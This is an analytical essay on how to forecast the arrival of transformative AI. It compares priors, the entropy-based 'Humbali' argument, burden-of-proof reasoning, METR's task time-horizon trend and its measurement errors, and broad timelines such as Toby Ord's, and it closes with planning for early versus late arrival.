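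Trying several variables and keeping the one that gives the most believable forecast is harder to defend. Davidson sometimes adjusts his inputs until both the inputs and the forecast look reasonable. That is fair if his sense of what is reasonable comes from the history of technology, but if it comes from using the latest AI systems, he has used his final forecast as his prior.

A safer procedure is to give each variable an initial weight and update the weights on the evidence. Davidson tried this with equal initial weights on calendar-year trials and on a version of the compute trials in which one doubling of compute counts as much as one doubling of research. The compute version had given a higher probability to AGI arriving by 2020, so when it hadn't arrived, that version's weight fell from 50% to 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 13% with fixed weights and was 8.3% with updated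 weights.

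## Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

A forecaster who has carefully weighed several priors may still have made a mistake that she can't see. That possibility alone is not, in general, a reason to expect AI later, though many people think it is.

### Humbali's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) gave the argument to an invented character called Humbali in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue partly about Cotra's report on biological anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky declines to name a year for AGI, but admits that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. Humbali then reasons as follows.

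1. Yudkowsky may be wrong.
2. He puts more probability than Cotra into each year before 2050, so his distribution is less spread out, or has lower entropy.
3. To the extent that he may be wrong, he should move towards a distribution with higher entropy.
4. That distribution has a later median, so he should expect AGI later.

Yudkowsky replies that the argument proves too much. Our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone might reason as Gott did and put the median another 50,000 years away. That forecast has much higher entropy than one with a median 30 years away, but it also implies near certainty that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years (99% according to Yudkowsky, 98% by Gott's rule). Humbali admits that anyone who claimed this would be overconfident. In the comments, Rafael Harth offers a uniform distribution over the next 10,000 years as another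 example. It has very high entropy but leaves only a 1% chance of AGI within a century.

Humbali then says that a wide distribution over the next century, with a median in 30 years, is about as uncertain as anyone could be. A later median would imply that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But a median of 300 years is just as neutral about whether AGI will come within 300 years, so Humbali's test favors 30 years only because he asks about 30 years.

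Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's report, never argued like this. He had met someone who was offended that he did not shift his forecast towards Cotra's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by 2022 Cotra had brought her own date forward to 2040.

### Entropy needs a scale

For a finite list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

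A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. With n possibilities, the maximum entropy is ln n, reached only when all are equally likely.

An arrival time can take any positive value, so there is no list to count. The forecaster has to choose a reference weighting m(t), which fixes how much each stretch of time counts, and measure the entropy of her density f(t) against it:

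H = −∫ f(t) ln(f(t)/m(t)) dt.

Humbali gives every year equal weight, m(t) = 1, without defending the choice. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would give equal weight to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, m(t) = 1/t.

Whether we give equal weight to each year or to each ratio can reverse which of two forecasts seems more uncertain. Suppose one forecaster spreads her belief evenly over 2 to 5 years from now, and another spreads his evenly over 80 to 120 years. With equal weight per year, her entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and his is ln 40, or 3.69, so he seems much less confident. He seems more confident with equal weight per ratio, which gives −0.12 for her and −0.91 for him. (Entropy can be negative here, and only the difference matters.) The order reverses because his range is longer in years, 40 compared with 3, but its end is only 1.5 times its beginning, while the end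 of hers is 2.5 times its beginning.

The "most ignorant" distribution, meaning the one with the highest entropy, also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If she fixes only the range, it is uniform when she weights years equally and log-uniform when she weights ratios equally. If she instead fixes the mean wait at μ, weights years equally and sets no upper bound, it is exponential, g(t) = (1/μ)e^(−t/μ).

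To see why, take any other density f with the same mean. Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

∫ f ln(g/f) dt ≤ ∫ (g − f) dt = 0.

The left side equals H(f) − (ln μ + 1), because −ln g is ln μ + t/μ, and t/μ averages to one. So H(f) is at most ln μ + 1, which is the entropy of the exponential.

| Held fixed | Reference | Highest-entropy distribution | Arrival before year 10 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
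| Range of 1 to 1,000 years | Equal weight per year | Uniform | 0.9% | 500 years |
| Mean of 145 years | Equal weight per year | Exponential | 6.7% | 100 years |
| Range of 1 to 1,000 years | Equal weight per ratio | Log-uniform | 33% | 32 years |

The exponential in the table has the same mean as the log-uniform prior, but its median is three times as late. Three people who followed Humbali's advice to maximise entropy could therefore disagree about the median by a factor of 16.

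davidad's commentary on Humbali, in *davidad s shortform*, is mainly about the reference weighting. Like Jaynes, he sees maximising entropy as departing from the reference only as far as the known facts require, and he suggests calling it "the principle of minimum updating". If a forecaster has no such facts, the method returns the reference, so how modest it is to maximise entropy depends on how reasonable the reference is.

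Equal weights are easy to defend for a shuffled pack of cards because relabeling the cards wouldn't change the problem. But as davidad notes, reversing the order of the years would completely change the problem of forecasting AGI. He thinks Humbali mainly wants to defend his own prior and turns to entropy because it looks mathematically objective.

### Higher entropy, earlier median

Humbali's conclusion doesn't follow even with equal weight per year. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, observes that moving probability from the peak of Cotra's forecast, around 2050, to earlier years, which have low probability in her forecast, produces a distribution with higher entropy and an earlier median.

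More uncertainty can mean an earlier median date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 90% chance of arriving in the 20 years after that, spread evenly within each period. Her forecast has an entropy of 3.32 and a median of 29 years. If she instead spreads the probability evenly over all 40 years, the entropy rises to 3.69 and the median falls to 20 years.

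A forecast can gain entropy without its median moving later. A forecaster could leave the half of her probability before 2050 where it is and spread the other half over more and more of the future. The entropy of her forecast would grow without limit while the median stayed at 2050. In the comments, davidad explains why it nevertheless seems natural that more uncertainty means a later date. He compares a forecast that gains entropy to heat spreading along a bar. In that case, the median keeps moving later because probability can spread into later years forever, but AGI cannot arrive in the past.

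### Mixing in a broad prior

A forecaster can better allow for error by asking what she would believe if her reasoning were worthless. She can then average that fallback with her forecast, weighting each by how much she trusts it.

Suppose the two forecasters from the entropy comparison each put 50% weight on their own reasoning and 50% on a prior over 1 to 1,000 years. The table shows the results for a log-uniform prior and a uniform prior.

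| | Forecast alone | Mixed with log-uniform | Mixed with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years: median | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 to 5 years: arrival before year 10 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 80 to 120 years: median | 100 years | 94 years | 115 years |
| 80 to 120 years: arrival before year 10 | 0% | 17% | 0.5% |

Doubt moves a forecast towards the median of the fallback prior, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its two parts. The fallback's median is 32 years for this log-uniform prior and 500 for the uniform prior over a thousand years. With the log-uniform fallback, a forecaster who expected AI within five years would therefore expect it slightly later, and one who expected it in about a century would expect it slightly earlier. Humbali's claim that doubt means a later date would hold for nearly everyone if the uniform prior were the right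 fallback, but he gives no reason to choose it.

Doubt shifts the medians much less than the ten-year probabilities or the chance of a very long wait, though people argue about whether it should shift the median. The first forecaster still puts half her probability between 2 and 5 years, so her median stays in that range. But she now gives a 10% chance to a wait of more than 250 years, which she had previously ruled out.

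Cotra's forecast, for example, happens to have the same median as the log-uniform prior, 32 years after her 2020 report, so mixing the two equally leaves the median at 2052. But it raises the chance of transformative AI by 2031 from 10% to 22%, and lowers the chance by 2100 from almost 80% to about 71%.

Whether a forecaster should mix at all depends on what her forecast already includes. The commenter Adele Lopez argues that a probability distribution already expresses uncertainty, so thinking "I may be wrong" should not change it without new evidence. This is right for someone who has already allowed for flaws in her methods. But many forecasts come from a model run as if its assumptions were true, so the spread of its results leaves out the chance that they are false. A forecaster who uses such a model should mix once to correct for this.

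If she mixes in the fallback every time someone tells her she may be wrong, she has no natural place to stop. The commenter CronoDAS raises this objection, and Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the question sounds just as forceful after someone has updated on it. If she gives the fallback half the weight each time, her original forecast keeps half its weight after one challenge and less than 0.1% after ten.

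It is more useful to ask how the forecaster might be wrong. Harth says that if she finds a faulty step in her reasoning, she should move back towards what she believed before that step, whether or not this raises her entropy. If she thinks she has overlooked some routes to AGI, she should ask whether they are likely to be faster or slower than the ones she considered. Yudkowsky says he shifts his own dates slightly later because events have usually taken longer than he guessed. He is correcting for an error whose direction he has observed, so the shift doesn't depend on Humbali's argument.

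### The burden of proof

A different argument for later dates is that transformative AI within a few decades is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, takes this argument seriously, partly because it was his first reaction. He was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

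He suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple reason to think it very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, for instance, they can point to the many start-ups that never came close. This is a prior, which she can try to overcome with evidence. So he looks for the prior behind the reaction to AI.

One candidate concerns his larger claim of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky answers that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before, and people built the first programmable computers less than a century ago. He also supposes a 10% chance that our descendants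 will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, which makes the chance of it happening in any one of those centuries about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his claim.

Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from 1 in 100,000, the evidence must be about 18,000 times as likely. An argument about AI would have to be very strong to provide such evidence. But the prior depends on treating centuries as interchangeable, much as Humbali treats years, and it applies to the claim about the most important century, not directly to transformative AI.

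Davidson's central estimates for AGI (8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100) are a much smaller obstacle. Karnofsky describes these as lower than his own figures, "but not much lower", though his figure for 2100 is more than three times as high. To move from Davidson's estimate for 2100 to his own, he would need evidence only about eight times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The factor is about seven for 2060 and less than 1.5 for 2036.

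Economic growth is a stronger reason for doubt about the near term. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while the AI Karnofsky describes might raise that to 100% or more. If such a change were close, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, but it was not when he wrote. He thought this was a reasonable ground for doubting dates up to 2036. Over a longer history, however, growth has mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another Open Philanthropy report, extends that pattern and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against relying on the projection, because the model does not fully fit the industrial revolution and researchers dispute whether growth accelerated steadily. The projection does show that the claim "the world doesn't change that fast" depends on how much history one includes.

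Karnofsky also considers the complaint that people have always said AI was imminent. A review by Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One period of excessive optimism is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than a long run of failed predictions would be. Karnofsky discloses that most of the reports he relies on also came from Open Philanthropy.

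He is most suspicious of very general rules, such as doubting anyone who says their cause is hugely important. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule that would reliably make them deny it. This objection isn't decisive, because a person with a lottery ticket should expect to lose, even though that rule misleads the winner. The winner can still check the numbers. Similarly, a low prior does little harm to someone who goes on to examine the evidence, but it becomes dangerous when people use it as a reason not to.

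How extraordinary it is to claim that transformative AI will arrive soon depends on the prior. To reach a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, a forecaster who starts from the log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years needs evidence that is twice as likely if AI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. The required ratio is 7 under Gott's rule, 37 under Davidson's calendar-year prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 110 under a uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence has already chosen a prior near the high end of this range, and should defend that choice. A confident claim that AI will *not* arrive for centuries also needs evidence, as Humbali had to admit.

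### Refusing to choose

A forecaster who finds no good reason to prefer one of these priors could refuse to pick one. Advocates of *imprecise probability* recommend that she keep every prior she cannot reject, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the range of answers. If she keeps Davidson's calendar-year version, Gott's rule and the log-uniform prior, her probability of transformative AI arriving within ten years ranges from 2.6% to 33%. Averaging the three answers would give 16%, but she may have no basis for weighting the priors equally.

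The range of probabilities from the three priors can be enough to make a decision. Suppose that preparing for AI costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if AI arrives within ten years. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival in that time is above 2%, which it is under all three priors. If preparing prevented a loss of only 2 units, the chance would have to be above 50%. It is lower than that under all three priors, so preparing would not be worthwhile.

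If preparing prevents a loss of 5, the threshold is 20%, which falls inside the range. Whether she should prepare now depends on which prior she uses, so she needs another rule. One cautious rule is to minimise the worst expected loss. Preparing costs 1 under every prior, while not preparing has an expected loss of 1.67 under the log-uniform prior, so she should prepare. A reviewer of Davidson's report suggested minimising the worst regret, which gives the opposite answer. Preparing could turn out 0.87 units worse than not preparing, if Davidson's prior is right, while not preparing could turn out at most 0.67 units worse than preparing. Both rules are reasonable, and she can't choose between them from the range alone.

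Yudkowsky also argues against avoiding probabilities altogether, on the grounds that people who plan for the future act as if some dates were more likely than others. Their choices therefore imply something like a distribution, even if they decline to state one. He adds that they should not expect the numbers to be very good. A defender of imprecise probability could reply that a single decision shows only which side of a threshold someone has acted on. If the threshold for preparing is 20%, a person who prepares could believe the probability is 21% or 90%.

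Evidence may not narrow the range quickly either. Suppose she learns something that is ten times as likely if AI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Her range then moves from 2.6–33% to 21–83%, which is twice as wide in percentage points. The limits of the range also depend on which priors she keeps. Adding the log-uniform prior over compute that starts at Grok 4 would have raised the original upper limit from 33% to 70%. Reporting the range still lets a reader see when a decision depends on the choice of prior, which a single figure of 16% would hide.

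## What evidence does to a broad prior

A forecaster with a log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years gives transformative AI a 33% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose she then learns something that is four times as likely if AI arrives within ten years as if it arrives later. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by four, to 4 to 2, which raises the chance to 67%.

Her median falls from 32 years to 5.6. The evidence doesn't favour any date within the ten years over another, so she still spreads the 67% evenly on a log scale between 1 and 10 years. She reaches 50% three quarters of the way along that scale, at 10^0.75 years. Evidence of the same strength against early arrival would instead lower her odds of arrival within ten years to 1 to 8, or 11%, and raise her median to 75 years.

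Statisticians call the number that multiplies the odds a *likelihood ratio*. The table shows what different ratios do to this prior.

| Likelihood ratio for arrival within ten years | Chance within ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 67% | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 50% | 10 years |
| 1 (no evidence) | 33% | 32 years |
| 1/2 | 20% | 56 years |
| 1/4 | 11% | 75 years |
| 1/10 | 5% | 89 years |

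Evidence moves a narrow prior much less. A log-normal with the same 32-year median but a standard deviation of only a quarter of an order of magnitude gives a 2.3% chance of arrival within ten years. A ratio of four raises that to 8.5% and brings the median forward only to 30 years. A forecaster with a broad prior has to judge the strength of evidence carefully, because mistaking a ratio of two for a ratio of four nearly halves her median.

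### METR's time horizons

People who expect transformative AI soon often cite a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model runs.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits the curve

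P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. The curve falls slowly, so the model's 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

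### Wyeth's objections

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, argued that readers were wrong to treat this trend as support for AGI before 2030. He described his uncertainty about the date as "in the exponent", which is what the log-uniform prior represents. His median was still somewhere between the middle of 2030 and 2040. Moving the prior over 1 to 1,000 years to a median like that takes a likelihood ratio of about two, so he was not starting from ignorance.

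Wyeth complained first that the line had few points on it. He also thought it wouldn't lead to AGI by 2030 even if it stayed straight. METR's own extrapolation reached tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth required AGI to be capable of any intellectual task a person can do, and he thought inventing an important idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD.

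Forecasters with earlier dates replied that AI would speed up AI research and bend the line upwards. Wyeth answered that this was no longer a straight-line extrapolation, and that the line presumably already included any help from AI coding tools since 2023. He also found the argument circular, because faster trial and error brings AGI sooner only if trial and error with current methods leads to AGI, which was the point in dispute.

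His last objection, which he held least firmly, was to the choice of systems. The line joined ordinary language models to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chess and Go programs also search, and they beat people at long tasks years ago, so including them would have flattened the line. He admitted there were good reasons to leave them out.

Several commenters thought Wyeth applied uneven standards. He had mentioned low interest rates as a sign that AGI was not near, since investors who expected it would presumably borrow and spend more now. One commenter asked how he could dismiss METR's chart for having too few points and then cite a single number with many other causes. Another argued that the institutions that set prices don't think about AGI at all. If so, interest rates would be equally low whether AGI was near or far, and the likelihood ratio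 would be one. Wyeth said he had meant interest rates only as an example of a reasonable baseline.

The reply about PhDs was stronger. A commenter pointed out that students divide a thesis into tasks of a week or so and get regular feedback from a supervisor, so a system with a one-week horizon might complete one. Wyeth said his doctoral work felt more like one continuous project.

Two *AI 2027* authors pointed out that they had not based the scenario's predictions, which Wyeth had criticised, mainly on METR's report. One said that the scenario was almost finished before the report came out, and that the chart had left him slightly relieved and moved him towards later dates. Wyeth called the same chart one of his few reasons in recent years to move towards earlier ones.

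The same evidence can shorten one forecaster's timeline and lengthen another's. Suppose METR's trend is four times as likely if AGI is 3 to 10 years away as if it is nearer or further off. A forecaster with a log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years then moves her median from 32 years to 8.5. Another with a log-uniform prior over 1 to 10 years moves his from 3.2 years to 4.8. They agree about the evidence, but the first had expected a longer wait than the trend suggests and the second a shorter one.

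In 2026 Wyeth added a note at the top of his post saying that he seemed to have been wrong. He didn't explain which argument had failed, but in 2025 he had told a commenter that he would change his mind if METR's results held up, and they did. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months from o1 would have produced a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes by the time Opus 4.6 was released. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is nearly twice that figure.

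Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes 3.8 doublings. That would happen by spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by spring 2028 at the older rate. Reaching the length of a four-year PhD, about 8,000 hours, would take another 5.6 doublings, until early 2029 or mid-2031. Wyeth's stricter definition therefore now delays the extrapolated date by two or three years. A longer trend line does not resolve his separate doubt about whether the trend leads to AGI at all.

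### Errors in the horizons

Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which makes its time horizon hard to estimate. METR reported in March 2026 that none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Dropping the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

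A model's fitted 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. If METR changes every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds a bias in the other direction, because METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

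Most of these errors affect the height of the line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler found that systematic mistakes in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves an extrapolated date by only five to eight months. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the slope wrong.

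In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal ratios of task length are equally hard to achieve. He let difficulty follow any smooth curve as task length grew, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had passed that range by the end of 2024, so it can't explain the rapid growth since.

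### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR based the original trend entirely on software and research tasks, which Lee notes are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much human work has changing goals and depends on other people, who may disagree about whether it was done well.

METR's latest update addresses part of this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models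 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's benchmark with work inside AI companies. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks, after correcting in AI's favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He expected some gap, because a specialist may finish a METR task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers who set its official length.

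A constant 33-fold gap would matter little to a forecast, since it is only five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening because horizons on real work grow slowly. The data he relies on support this less clearly than he suggests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

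Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is rough, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours. The results suggest that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks but remain unreliable on short ones, so whether progress looks fast depends largely on the threshold.

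### What ratio the trend deserves

The likelihood ratio is the probability of METR's trend if transformative AI will arrive within ten years, divided by its probability if it won't. The first probability can't exceed one, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the second. If a forecaster thinks there was a 25% chance of horizons growing like this even with transformative AI more than a decade away, the ratio is at most four, and if she thinks the chance was 50%, at most two.

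That could plausibly happen because developers train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and METR's original tasks have checkable answers too. Horizons could then grow for years while judgment lagged behind, as METR's recent results suggest it does. To justify a ratio of ten, a forecaster would have to be at least 90% sure that this wouldn't produce such a trend. A ratio between two and four seems more reasonable.

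With that range, the log-uniform prior gives a 50 to 67% chance of arrival within ten years. The probability rises from 12.5% to between 22% and 36% under Gott's rule, and from 2.6% to between 5% and 10% under Davidson's calendar-year prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300. So two people who agree about METR's trend can still disagree widely about the date if they start from different priors.

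The ratio should be lower if people chose the chart because it was steep. Suppose there are five independent measures of progress, each with a 20% chance of looking this impressive when transformative AI is far off. A measure picked in advance could justify a ratio of five. But the chance that at least one looks this impressive is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so a forecaster who hears only about the most impressive one should use a ratio of at most 1.5. Wyeth's complaint about which systems belong on the line is a version of this worry. The worry applies less to results since 2025, because METR had already chosen its method.

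### The report on Anthropic

In November 2026 a second piece of evidence led many forecasters to revise their estimates. After spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researchers concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

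After the report, Kokotajlo said an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, seemed likely in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

If this evidence were independent of the time horizons and also deserved a ratio of four, the combined ratio would be 16. The log-uniform forecaster would then give an 89% chance of arrival within ten years, with a median of 3.7 years. But METR's estimate for Anthropic also relies on easily checked tasks, so anyone who attributes the time-horizon trend to such tasks would expect the second trend too. Only the evidence that AI itself is causing the acceleration is new. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful before publication, so outside readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

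A large update isn't a sign of error in itself, because someone with a broad prior should expect to change her forecast a lot whenever strong evidence arrives, as long as she can't predict the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only a small change to his forecast. He argues that anyone who made a large one had probably misjudged the earlier evidence, since people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for months. That may be true of some forecasters.

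### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord also reaches a broad distribution, but he starts from what experts believe after seeing the evidence rather than from a prior. In his Forethought essay, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. To hold one, a forecaster has to think it very unlikely that some of her peers see things more clearly than she does. Many of those peers, including people known for expecting AI soon, have broad distributions themselves.

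This argument works best when the experts think independently. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and one of Wyeth's commenters compared them to a network whose clusters share views on timelines. Ten forecasters who have persuaded one another deserve less weight than ten independent ones. But Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weights, because any fair mixture of the published forecasts is a wide distribution.

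Ord counts AI as transformative if it could take over the world were it misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median, 2038, was about 12 years away when he wrote. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, and a log-uniform prior with the same 80% interval runs from about 1.9 to 155 years.

| Arrival | Ord | Log-uniform, 1.9 to 155 years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 10% | 10% |
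| 3 to 5 years | about 10% | 12% |
| 5 to 12 years | about 30% | 20% |
| 12 to 100 years | 40% | 48% |
| After 100 years | 10% | 10% |

The log-uniform prior gives a 22% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's "1 in 5", but its median is 17 years. The difference comes from years 5 to 12, where Ord puts 1.5 times as much probability as the prior does. It takes little evidence to move from a broad prior to a view like his. With a log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of arrival within 12 years raises the probability of that to 50%.

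### Why published forecasts differ

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
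| AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations fully automatable | 2098 |

The average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell within five years from about 50 years away to about 5, according to a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. Kokotajlo's figure in the table predates his remark about 2027.

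The researchers' two answers show that wording alone can produce most of the spread in the table, but it can't explain all of it. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered the same question, about the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, though their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal.

Those three had access to much the same public evidence, so they must have differed in their priors or in the likelihood ratios they gave to that evidence. Forecasters rarely publish either one separately. Since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier. That would happen if they started from different priors and read the new evidence in roughly the same way, like the two forecasters who updated on METR's trend, but the shifts could have other causes. Differences in evidence may now matter more than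 in 2023, because METR's staff and Anthropic's employees have seen results that other forecasters haven't.

### Summarising a broad distribution

A single year is a poor summary of forecasts like these. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was four years away, which most people would hear as "between 3 and 5 years", but his 80% interval ran from 1 year to 25. Ord adds that if the named year passes without transformative AI, people will dismiss whoever named it, and he expects this to happen to *AI 2027*.

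The mean is worse, because it depends heavily on the longest waits. Ord puts 10% of his probability beyond 100 years. Those waits add 20 years to his mean if they average 200 years, but 1,000 years if they average 10,000. Any chance that transformative AI never comes makes the mean infinite.

Probabilities for periods that matter to a decision are more useful. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

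### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may neglect the chance that it comes late. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different government in Washington and high unemployment caused by AI. Plans that depend on today's politics might then fail, and ideas that seem hopeless now might be feasible.

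A later date also leaves time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have any influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives early. Wyeth had made a similar point in 2025, warning that people who treat AGI by 2030 as nearly certain give up careers and influence they would need if it came around 2040.

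Others accept Ord's broad distribution and still think most people should focus on early arrival, because their work would have more effect in that case. Few people are working on the problem now, so each adds more. The world would also be more like today's, and so easier to plan for. Early arrival is probably more dangerous too, so there is more harm to prevent. They add that work designed for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is of little use if AI arrives in three.

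Ord agrees that present neglect raises the value of direct work now, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Whether it does depends on the probability of early arrival and on how much good each kind of work would do. Suppose a person can prepare either for arrival within five years or for later arrival, and that neither kind of work helps in the other case. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, preparing for it is better only if that work would do more than four times as much good, when needed, as preparing for later arrival would, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. For someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance, the early work only has to do more good than the later work would.
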